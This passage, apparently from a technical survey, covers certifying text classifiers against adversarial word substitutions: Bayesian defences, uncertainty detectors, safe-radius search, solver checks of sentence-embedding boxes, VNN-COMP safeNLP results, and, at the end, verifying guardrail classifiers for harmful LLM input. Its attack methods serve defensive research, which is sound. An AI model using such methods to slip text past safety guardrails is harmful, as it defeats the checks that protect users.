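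The experiments used MNIST and two small regression datasets, not text. The table gives accuracy on MNIST for some of the defences, with attacks limited to a straight-line distance of 2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Proactive, one attack step plus noise | 96% | 67% |
| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
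| Reactive, updating θ for each input | 89% | 81% |

The adversarial training in this comparison was weak because it used attacks with one gradient step, while the test attack used 50. Adding random noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, which is strong evidence that the noise helped in this setting. This result does not show that the Bayesian defence would beat adversarial training that uses many-step attacks.

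Arce and colleagues also warn about combining Bayesian inference with adversarial training informally. An earlier method alternated between sampling parameters that make the loss low and sampling altered data that make it high. They prove that no joint distribution can have both these conditional distributions, because the loss would have to appear in it with opposite signs. The alternating procedure therefore does not sample from any valid posterior, though it may still be useful as a training method.

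### Failure rates from random substitutions

A tester can also apply Bayes' rule directly to a classifier's results on altered texts. Let θ now be the share of a text's allowed versions that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 versions at random and the classifier gets all of them right. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior density is 1,001 · θ¹⁰⁰⁰. The probability that θ is below some value L is L¹⁰⁰¹, and setting this to 0.001 gives

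L = 0.001^(1/1001) ≈ 0.993

The tester can therefore be 99.9% sure that the classifier is right on at least 99.3% of the versions. One error among the 1,000 would lower the 99.3% to about 99.1%.

For a typical film review with 10³¹ versions, even a failure rate of 0.1% means the classifier gets 10²⁸ versions wrong, and an attacker needs only one. After n correct answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6.9/n, so a billion correct answers would still allow about 7 × 10²² failures. To rule out even one failure this way, the tester would need more samples than there are versions.

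The errors that matter most to an attacker may also be too rare to appear in a random sample. In the earlier example of a review with 30 replaceable words, the classifier mislabeled fewer than one random copy in a million, so a test of 1,000 copies would miss every error more than 99.9% of the time.

A different prior does not solve the problem. The uniform prior gives perfect robustness a probability of zero, so a tester might instead assign it 50% and spread the rest evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 correct answers, the posterior probability of perfect robustness is 99.9%. Nearly all of that increase comes from assuming that tiny failure rates are unlikely. If the only alternative were a failure rate of one in a million, the same answers would raise the probability of perfect robustness from 50% to only about 50.025%.

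The estimate is still a useful measure of average robustness, for example to accidental rewording, if the random substitutions resemble the ones people make. In the smoothing example, the same bound of 0.993 on the vote led to a worst-case certificate only because a separate argument limited how many votes an attacker could change.

Sampling networks is more informative than sampling texts, because a sound verifier covers every version of the text in each check and only the choice of networks is random. If the verifier certifies a text for 1,000 networks drawn from a posterior, the same calculation shows with 99.9% probability that P_safe is at least 0.993. Wicker and colleagues (2023) argue that such statistical bounds may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

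### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A classifier could refuse to answer when it is unsure. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when every answer is equally likely. High entropy is a natural sign of a hard sample. An adversarial sample can have low entropy, because an attacker can look for a version on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

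Feng and colleagues tested this on images. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their attack first changed the predicted label, then took further steps to reduce the uncertainty. On colour photographs, the three Bayesian methods they tested scored about 20%, so uncertainty was typically lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. HMC scored 60% on handwritten digits but only 41% on images of clothing.

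*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty checks to Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, and tests them on questions altered by TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that change characters. One check rejects a question if the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word or word piece of the answer is above a threshold, which ranges from 1.62 for fact-checking to 2.04 for commonsense questions. An even split between three labels has an entropy of 1.10 with natural logarithms, or 1.58 with base 2, both below the lowest threshold. So if the answer has to begin with one of three labels, the check would reject a question only if the model also gave probability to other words.

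The other check asks the model whether it is sure of its answer and calculates

c = p_sure / (p_sure + p_unsure)

To train the score, the researchers labelled questions "sure" if the original model answered them correctly and "unsure" if it did not. The score will therefore catch an attacked question only if that question resembles those the model answered incorrectly before any attack.

Abouzaid and colleagues combined both checks with a method that modifies the model's internal vectors. The combination improved accuracy under attack by up to 64.9% and lowered attack success by up to 62.3%, and they conclude that it works better than any one of its parts. Because these gains come from the combination, they do not measure how well uncertainty alone detects altered texts.

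Standard text attacks can make such detectors look better than they are. TextFooler stops at the first word where a substitute changes the label, which often leaves the text close to the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep replacing words until the classifier gives the wrong label high confidence. If a classifier with one logit gives no answer below 70% confidence, the attacker has to push the logit at least 0.85 past zero. This is probably possible for many reviews after ordinary training, since substitutions often changed predictions made with more than 70% confidence.

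Other detectors look for signs of the substitution itself. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) masks the most important words one at a time and measures how far the text's internal representation moves, on the theory that adversarial words cause unusually large shifts. A small recurrent network then classifies the pattern of shifts. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a network trained to spot replaced words. It masks the most suspicious words and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a threshold. Neither method depends on the classifier being unsure, so either might catch a confident error. But masking "awful" in an unaltered one-line review can also change the prediction sharply, so short or hard texts are a likely source of false alarms.

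Interval bounds could prove that a classifier with a refusal rule won't give a wrong label to any allowed version of a review. Suppose an unaltered positive review has a logit of 2, and IBP proves that no allowed version has a logit below −0.5. The review has no ordinary certificate, because some versions might get the wrong label. But if the classifier refuses to answer when its confidence is below 70%, it would label a version negative only at a logit of −0.85 or lower, so it would refuse to answer on any version it would otherwise mislabel. The attacker could still force a refusal, so someone would have to read the reviews that the classifier refuses to label.

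## Measuring how much change each text withstands

A certificate for a fixed perturbation set gives a yes-or-no answer for each text. The maximal safe radius is the largest amount of change to a text that cannot alter the classifier's prediction. Researchers measure this change either as a distance between word vectors or as a number of replaced words. The certified radii from smoothing are lower bounds on the maximal safe radius, counted in words or edits.

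### Distances and word counts

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, use distance. They choose one or more positions in a text x and find the largest ε for which

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x′ differs from x only in the vectors at those positions. Counted in words, the radius is the largest r such that no combination of up to r allowed substitutions changes the prediction.

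The two measures can give different results. In the "good film" example, the score is 0.45, and moving the vector of "good" by a distance ε lowers the score by at most 1.12ε, so the radius for that word is 0.45/1.12, or about 0.40. The vector of "fine" is 0.45 away from that of "good", outside the safe ball, although the classifier labels "fine film" correctly. The radius in words is two, the maximum for a two-word text, because all six versions have positive scores.

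Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so the time needed can grow exponentially. Researchers therefore enclose it between two limits:

largest radius proved safe ≤ maximal safe radius ≤ distance to the nearest known error

An attack that finds a closer error lowers the upper limit, and a more precise verifier raises the lower one. When the limits are distances, they may never meet if the attack uses only real words. Suppose the attacker may also replace "good" with "dull", whose vector is (0.2, 0.1). The score falls to −0.4, so there is an error at a distance of 0.81. If no closer word causes an error, a perfect search gives an upper limit of 0.81, but a perfect verifier gives a lower limit of 0.40 because the nearest error is at a point that belongs to no word. Two of the same researchers, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), later raised this objection in *The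 King is Naked*. They call the continuous definition ill-posed for language, since a small region of errors that contains no word can stop the safe ball from growing.

### Tree search and linear bounds

For the upper limit, La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node in the tree stands for a set of positions to change, with one position at the first level, two at the second, and so on. The search expands the node v with the highest value of

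Q(v)/N(v) + α √(2 ln N(v′) / N(v))

where v′ is the node above v, N counts visits and Q records how far replacements at those positions have lowered the classifier's confidence. The first term favours positions that have already done damage, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. At each new node, the program samples 1,000 replacements from the nearest words and passes the results back up the tree.

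A filter removes replacements with an unsuitable part of speech, but it does not require replacements to be synonyms. In one successful attack, replacing "horrible" and "horribly" with "gratifying" and "decently" changed the classification of "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" to positive. Some upper limits on how much change a text withstands therefore come from texts whose meaning has changed.

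The lower limits come from two verifiers that use linear bounds, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) uses a backward pass to compute these bounds for an LSTM. La Malfa and colleagues fix the vectors of the words not being changed and look for the largest ball that the bounds can certify.

The researchers trained more than 20 three-layer convolutional networks and LSTMs with 256 hidden units, all in the ordinary way. They cut texts to at most 100 words for IMDB, 25 for SST, 49 for AG News and 14 for NEWS, a set of short news items in seven classes. The table gives averages over 100 texts per dataset for changes to one word, with 50-dimensional word vectors. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, so no two vectors are more than 7.07 apart. The lower limits for AG News are conversions from rounded figures.

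| Texts | Word vectors | Lower limit | Distance to nearest damaging word found | Words with a damaging replacement | Texts with a damaging replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Learned with the task | 0.394 | 0.410 | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| IMDB | GloVe | 0.133 | 0.390 | 5.1% | 39.7% |
| AG News | Learned with the task | 0.014 | 0.396 | 15.6% | 50.0% |
| AG News | GloVe | 0.035 | 0.438 | 10.8% | 22.4% |
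| SST | Learned with the task | 0.029 | 0.444 | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| SST | GloVe | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4% | 81.1% |
| NEWS | GloVe | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0% | 96.5% |

With GloVe vectors, the upper figure is about three times the lower one on IMDB and about 30 times on NEWS. In the first row, the lower limit is an average over all words, while the distance covers only the 1.4% of words for which the search found an error, so their close match doesn't mean that the radius is almost known. The paper's main table gives much higher upper limits, such as 95% of the largest possible distance for IMDB with GloVe, because it assigns that largest distance to every word without a known error.

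With 10-dimensional vectors on IMDB, the lower limit for some words exceeded the largest possible distance, which proves that no replacement for any one of those words, synonym or not, can change the prediction.

### What the distances showed

Networks with small embeddings had much larger certified radii. On SST, the average certified radius fell from 27.8% of the largest possible distance with five dimensions to 0.2% with 100. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as embeddings grow, and say that the tree search confirms the trend. But their attack results compare only 50 and 100 dimensions, on NEWS, and with GloVe the attack succeeded less often at 100 dimensions (89.7% of texts) than at 50 (96.5%). The decline in certified radii may come partly from looser bounds. A classifier can also have large radii and poor accuracy. On AG News, the five-dimensional network had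 the largest radii of its kind but was only 41.4% accurate.

Counter-fitting the word vectors doubled the average lower limit for that network, but for one set of 50-dimensional vectors the limit fell by a third. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors on AG News, the lower limit was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of words changed, as it would be if their effects added up. Measured by the largest change in any coordinate, it was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three and 0.008 for five.

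Long texts tended to withstand more change. According to La Malfa and colleagues, this is because the evidence in a long review is spread over many words, while a short sentence may depend on one or two. But length is not the only factor. With GloVe vectors, a one-word change could change the classification of fewer AG News articles than IMDB reviews, although the articles were shorter.

The lower limits were smallest for the first words of a text for LSTMs, but not for convolutional networks. The paper attributes this to the LSTM itself, because an early word influences every later step. But linear bounds also lose precision at each step, so the verifier could produce the same pattern even if the network were equally sensitive to all words.

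A distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real words are. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares radii with the distances between words for a small experimental classifier. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and a radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms.

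### TextVerifier

Counting replaced words avoids this problem, and the lower and upper limits can meet, because each text has a finite number of versions. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) tests these versions in rounds. The program skips function words and takes synonyms for the rest from counter-fitted vectors. In round one, it runs the classifier on every version with one replaced word. The search ends if any of them changes the label. Otherwise, one change is safe, and the program looks for an upper limit. It adds the most damaging substitutions one at a time until the label changes, then restores any original words it can without changing the label back. Round two tests every pair of substitutions, and so on.

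Both limits are valid whenever someone stops the program. The lower limit comes from checking all smaller changes, and the upper limit comes from a text that the classifier gets wrong. More time can only narrow the gap if the program keeps the lowest upper limit found so far. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the limits were 1 and 9 after round one and met at 3 in round three. Sun and Ruan report the smallest number of changes that flips the label, so the largest safe number here is 2.

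The idea of tightening both limits over time came from work on images, in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). TextVerifier needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for BERT. The table gives the average upper limit, as a number of words, after the first round.

| Texts | BERT | Convolutional | LSTM | Best of six other attacks on BERT |
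|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.23 |
| IMDB | 4.50 | 2.12 | 3.10 | 4.87 |
| Yelp | 4.12 | 3.55 | 3.58 | 6.10 |
| AG News | 3.67 | 2.72 | 3.76 | 5.96 |

The comparison with other attacks is rough. The averages cover only successful attacks, so each attack's figure may refer to different texts, and the attacks use different word lists. The texts may also have differed in length. Sun and Ruan capped IMDB reviews at 50 words, but the standard deviation they report for one rival attack is slightly larger than is possible for counts between 1 and 50 with the average they report.

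In a test on 1,000 sentences, BERT classified almost 900 correctly, and the upper and lower limits met by round two for more than 850 of these. The program therefore works quickly, but one or two substitutions could flip about 95% of the correctly classified sentences. The program takes longest on robust texts because it has to rule out more combinations. A text with 50 replaceable words and 20 synonyms for each has 1,000 versions with one change, 490,000 with two and 157 million with three. For this reason, Sun and Ruan limited the number of synonyms per word to 20, or 50 on MR. They used a desktop computer with one graphics card and published running times only for MR, as a plot.

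*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports times for a similar exhaustive check with at most five synonyms per word. For BERT on MR, proving a text safe took 0.24 seconds for one change, 2.5 seconds for two and 21 seconds for three. On IMDB, it took 3 seconds for one change, 4 minutes for two and almost 2 hours for three.

A verifier can prove robustness faster by covering many versions of an input at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) bounds the effect of changing a few pixels in an image, and its theorems also apply to word replacement. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) use a single run of a specially trained convolutional network to compute a lower limit on the number of character edits a text withstands. On AG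 News, they certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two.

### Fragile texts behind an average

Yang and colleagues checked 200 texts from each dataset. Subtracting their results for successive numbers of changes gives the share of texts with each radius. The table shows these shares for BERT.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | No safe change | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
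| MR | 89.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.5% | 43.5% |
| IMDB | 92.3% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 61.5% |
| SNLI | 90.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

The clean accuracies are within three points of one another, but a single substitution can flip the prediction for 71% of the SNLI texts and only 13% of the IMDB reviews. A more accurate network can also be less robust. On SNLI, an LSTM was six points less accurate than BERT, yet its predictions withstood any single substitution for 43% of the texts, compared with 29% for BERT.

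The radius also varies between texts in the same dataset. On MR, 20% of the texts have no protection against even one substitution, while 32.5% withstand any four. Whoever runs the classifier could send the first group to a human reader. La Malfa and colleagues compare individual words in the same way, marking those with the smallest lower limits as the ones the prediction depends on. In one positive IMDB review, this comparison identified "many", which LIME, a common method for explaining predictions, had missed. Replacing "many" with "worst" flipped the label.

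A text can have a small radius and still rarely fail. Yang and colleagues found errors on 89.9% of IMDB reviews with an attack that changed 4.5 words on average. When they replaced up to a quarter of each review's words at random, BERT classified more than nine in ten versions correctly for 90.7% of the reviews.

A small radius is not always a fault, at least when any word may replace any other. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the minimum number of words someone must change in an unsafe request to remove its unsafe meaning. If that number is two, a correct detector of unsafe requests can withstand at most one change.

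### Fragile texts and hard texts

None of these three studies measures whether the texts with small radii are also the hard samples, those classified wrongly or with low confidence. La Malfa and colleagues list confidence beside the number of replaceable words for three AG News articles. In the article classified with 53% confidence, the search could flip the label by replacing any one of 47 of the 48 words. The same was true of three of the 33 words in the article at 75% and none of the 42 in the one at 86%. The number of replaceable words falls as confidence rises, as one would expect, but three examples can't establish a pattern. TextVerifier's results and those of Yang and colleagues do not relate the radius to confidence.

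Texts that are hard to classify and texts with a small radius probably overlap only partly. In the "good film" example, the radius is the margin divided by the sensitivity of the score, so a text with twice the margin but three times the sensitivity has a smaller radius. A text that the classifier confidently gets wrong is hard by definition, but its wrong label may survive large changes.

Raina and Gales come closest to a direct test. For each text, they recorded the smallest change in meaning, measured by vector distance, at which TextFooler changed the classifier's prediction. They called a text attackable if this distance was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35. As noted earlier, low confidence was poor at identifying attackable SST sentences, but high confidence identified robust ones almost as well as a trained detector did (F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.48). On tweets labelled by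 emotion, confidence was nearly as good as the detector at identifying attackable texts (0.46 against 0.52) but much worse at identifying robust ones (0.10 against 0.22).

These rankings also depend on the attack, because each attack gives only an upper limit on the radius. Against BERT on SST, four attacks individually succeeded on 64% to 81% of the correctly classified sentences, but together they succeeded on 96%. With an exhaustive check, the rankings no longer depend on the search method, but they still depend on the word list.

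The training method matters too, since the errors that remained after IBP training were mostly on reviews with low confidence. La Malfa and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Sun and Ruan measured radii only for networks with ordinary training, so we cannot tell from their results whether data augmentation or certified training would help the same texts withstand more change.

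## Solvers applied to regions of sentence embeddings

Complete verifiers are too slow to check a whole transformer like BERT, so some researchers divide the system into two parts. A large pretrained network turns each sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding, and a small classifier labels that vector. A complete verifier can check the small classifier on a whole region of vectors, but the proof does not cover the large network.

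### From a sentence to a box

*ANTONIO* (2023) introduced a software library for building such regions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, applied the approach to two tasks where a wrong answer could cause legal or medical harm. The first dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 questions, and the classifier has to recognise the half that ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The second contains 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical questions that a chatbot might have to refuse to answer.

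A program makes several altered versions of each positive sentence, meaning one the classifier should recognise. Some contain typing errors, such as "Are you a robt?". Others repeat or delete a word, change the tense or add a negation. Two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, rephrase whole sentences. Casadio and colleagues leave out single-word synonym swaps because the rephrasings already include such changes.

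Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to embed whole sentences, then turns the original sentence and its altered versions into vectors, which the method reduces to 30 numbers each. The region for that sentence is the smallest box that contains these vectors. Unlike the word-level boxes of Jia and colleagues described above, which enclose every allowed substitute, this box encloses only a sample of five or six altered sentences, so another typing error may produce a vector outside it.

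Rotating the coordinate axes before drawing the box can make the box much smaller. Suppose three versions of a sentence have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). An upright box around them is a square with an area of 4, although the points lie on a line. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns one of them with that line, and the box shrinks to a line segment. Casadio and colleagues choose the rotation by singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.

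Even a rotated box contains far more than the sentences it came from. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, even if it is built from the vectors of only seven sentences. The convex hull of those vectors would be much tighter, but Casadio and colleagues reject it because construction time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A solver that accepts linear constraints might not need to construct the hull. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the seven vectors, so the solver could take the seven weights as its inputs.

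### How a solver checks a box

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, about 4,200 weights in all. To check a box, the solver looks for a point inside it that the classifier labels negative. It returns SAT if such a point exists and UNSAT if none does. Casadio and colleagues use the solver Marabou, which combines the simplex method for systems of linear inequalities with a search over the states of the ReLU units. Once the solver fixes which units output zero, the network is linear.

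For example, suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the margin is 0.3 + h₁ − 2h₂. Interval bounds put h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so they allow a margin as low as −0.7. The solver instead considers three cases:

- If x is at most 0, both units output zero and the margin is 0.3.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, only h₁ is active and the margin is 0.3 + x.
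- If x is above 0.5, both are active and the margin is 1.3 − x, which is at least 0.3.

The margin is never below 0.3, so the answer is UNSAT. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the margin would be −0.1 in the first case, and the solver would return SAT with a point such as x = −0.5.

With 128 units there are up to 2¹²⁸ cases, but most never arise because many units stay in one state throughout a small box. The solver can also discard a whole group of cases as soon as a bound proves them safe.

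Casadio and colleagues also used ERAN, a verifier based on linear bounds that is sound but incomplete. For an ordinarily trained classifier on R-U-A-Robot, ERAN verified 1.8% of the boxes built from word changes and Marabou verified 11.7%. For boxes built from Polyjuice rephrasings of medical queries, ERAN verified 50.1% and Marabou verified 61.6%. Each comparison used the same classifier and boxes, so the differences come entirely from the verifier.

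### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it should represent. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and nobody can run the embedding network backwards to see which sentences a box contains. A box can also miss valid rewordings or include sentences from the other class.

Casadio and colleagues give an example of the last problem. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embeddings of both sentences lie in a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, which is wrong for the second sentence.

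The researchers evaluate each set of boxes with three measures. Verifiability is the share of boxes that a verifier proves safe. Generalisability is the share of newly altered sentences whose vectors fall inside the boxes. Embedding error concerns sentences of the wrong class that fall inside verified boxes. The researchers also check the altered sentences using human raters, a count of shared word sequences and the angle between sentence vectors.

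The table shows how the first two measures trade off for an ordinarily trained classifier. A cube with a half-width of 0.05 extends 0.05 in each direction from the original vector along every coordinate.

| Data | Region | Regions verified by ERAN | New altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | One box around the whole positive class | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% |
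| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes from word changes | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Medical | One box around the whole positive class | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Medical | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Medical | Boxes from Polyjuice rephrasings | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. Making a cube ten times narrower in each of 30 dimensions divides its volume by 10³⁰. ERAN could not verify the large box around the positive class, even after it was shrunk to exclude known negative sentences. Splitting the class into 50 to 250 clusters with a box around each raised the verified share to at most 4.1%.

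Whether a region can be verified depends on its shape as well as its size. On R-U-A-Robot, Marabou verified 11.7% of the boxes built from sentences with word changes but only 1.8% of the larger cubes, although their average volumes were similar (1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ for the boxes and 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ for the cubes). The medical comparison is less controlled, because the Polyjuice boxes were about 200 times as large as the cubes on average.

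Generalisability counts sentences in all the boxes, including boxes that the verifier could not prove safe. If the new sentences were spread evenly over the word-change boxes, about 5.6% of them would lie in a box that Marabou verified for the ordinary classifier, far less than the 47.7% in the table. The equivalent figure for the smallest cubes, using ERAN's results, is about 1.7%, so the word-change boxes are still more useful.

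The new sentences also closely resemble the ones that defined the boxes. The R-U-A-Robot test used 144,500 new sentences, about 42 for each original question, made by the same kinds of character and word changes. Some changes, such as putting a verb into the past tense, may produce the same sentence every time. A question that a user phrases independently is a harder test, and it could easily fall outside the boxes.

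### Training on points inside the boxes

Casadio and colleagues considered three explanations for why robust training makes classifiers easier to verify. The extra examples might improve the boundary between the classes, in which case data augmentation should be enough. Adversarial examples in general might help, in which case ordinary PGD training on cubes should work as well. Or the examples might have to come from regions that reflect how people reword sentences.

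To test this, they compared an ordinary classifier with several others of the same design. For data augmentation, they added altered copies of the positive sentences to the training data, five per sentence for character changes and six for word changes. For adversarial training, they used PGD to search a region for a point with a high loss:

x ← proj( x + γ · sign(∇L) )

Each step moves the vector x in the direction that raises the loss L, and "proj" brings x back if it has left the region. In a cube, the step size γ is the same for every coordinate. A box can be much wider in some coordinates than in others, so the researchers let γ differ between them.

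The ordinary classifier had a test accuracy of 93.6% on R-U-A-Robot and 94.5% on the medical queries. For this classifier, Marabou verified between 4.4% and 11.7% of the boxes on R-U-A-Robot, depending on the type of alteration, and between 61.6% and 66.8% on the medical queries. PGD training inside the boxes generally raised the share of verified boxes more than data augmentation or PGD training on cubes did. Training on Polyjuice boxes worked best, even when the verifier tested boxes built from other alterations.

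Adversarial training beat data augmentation here, which agrees with the word-level experiments, where training on damaging changes beat training on random ones. But the comparison does not include certified training with IBP, although intervals would be easy to compute for such a small classifier. Adding an IBP-trained classifier and checking it with Marabou would be a fair test, because an exact solver does not favour networks with tight interval bounds.

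A high verified share can also come from a bias towards positive answers, since every box in these tests belongs to the positive class. A classifier that called every question positive would pass every check but have an accuracy of only 50% on R-U-A-Robot. Data augmentation may increase this bias, because adding five altered copies of each positive question raises the share of positives in the training data from half to six sevenths. Interpreting the verified shares therefore also requires the accuracy on negative sentences.

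### safeNLP in the verification competitions

Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar turned this work into safeNLP, a benchmark for comparing verification tools. It has two small classifiers of the same design, one for each dataset, both trained with PGD inside the boxes. The boxes come from character changes, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings. The benchmark uses 1,080 randomly selected boxes, with a time limit of 20 seconds each, or six hours in total.

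The benchmark appears in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that answers "unknown" or runs out of time scores zero. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions gave no bonus for speed.

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that eight teams took part. Marabou, which came third overall, entered the safeNLP benchmark, and so did CORA, NeVer2 and nnenum. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose.

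Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and α,β-CROWN again came first. Marabou was no longer in the ranking. CORA and nnenum again listed safeNLP among their benchmarks. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme.

When two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that returned SAT and run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the UNSAT answer is wrong. This check would have mattered in 2024 for Marabou on a benchmark of image transformers. The α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version was unsound on that benchmark because an external optimiser could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

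Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. Suppose the lowest margin in a box is 0.00001. The box is safe, but a tool could return a point with that margin and claim an error within the tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the point must lie exactly within the box. If the network's output misses the error condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still scores, but its answer cannot be used to penalise a tool that returned UNSAT.

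Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The table gives the safeNLP results for nine of them. The score is each tool's points as a percentage of the highest total, with a minimum of zero.

| Tool | Correct UNSAT | Correct SAT | Penalised answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 96.9 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 0 | 86.8 |
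| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 76.2 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 0 | 18.8 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | 0.0 |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 661 | 0.0 |

Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved every box in safeNLP within the time limit, so the benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Casadio and colleagues had found that Marabou verified more boxes than α,β-CROWN, but a more precise solver can no longer settle more boxes than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark.

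Penalties changed the ranking more than unsolved boxes did. NeuralSAT solved 963 boxes, more than Bright's 937, but 86 penalties reduced its score to zero. The competition penalises a false proof and an invalid counterexample equally, so the totals do not show which mistake a tool made. Agate's developer reports a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. This probably explains why Agate lost points on 661 boxes, one fewer than the 662 that contain an error.

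SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. The attack found an error in all 662 unsafe boxes, but the bounds proved only 161 of the 418 safe boxes to be safe. For these small classifiers, a gradient attack therefore separated safe boxes from unsafe ones without error, while the simple proof method underestimated the safe share by more than half (14.9% instead of 38.7%). SobolBox, which samples points across the box and then refines the most promising ones, found errors in fewer than a third of the unsafe boxes.

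### What a tool ranking leaves out

All the tools check the same two classifiers, so their ranking compares the tools, not the classifiers. A tool could score 100 even if every box contained an error. The number of UNSAT verdicts is the useful figure for the classifiers. By this measure, they are safe on 418 boxes, or 38.7%, even after adversarial training. That total combines the two datasets, which can hide a large difference between them. For classifiers with ordinary training, Marabou verified several times as large a share of the medical boxes as of the R-U-A-Robot boxes.

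The verdicts also don't measure accuracy on negative sentences, because safeNLP has no boxes for that class. A box counts as SAT whether the classifier is wrong in a single corner or almost everywhere, so the verdicts don't show how much of the box it gets wrong. A classifier could therefore have many SAT boxes and still handle nearly all real questions correctly. It could also pass every box and fail on questions whose vectors lie outside them.

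### Guardrail classifiers and the final layer

A guardrail classifier flags harmful text going into or out of a language model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) adapted the rotated boxes to this task in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the final layer of each. This layer multiplies the network's last internal vector x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a text if the score is above a threshold τ.

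Such a simple layer needs no solver. On a box where coordinate i lies between ℓᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible value before the conversion is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢℓᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

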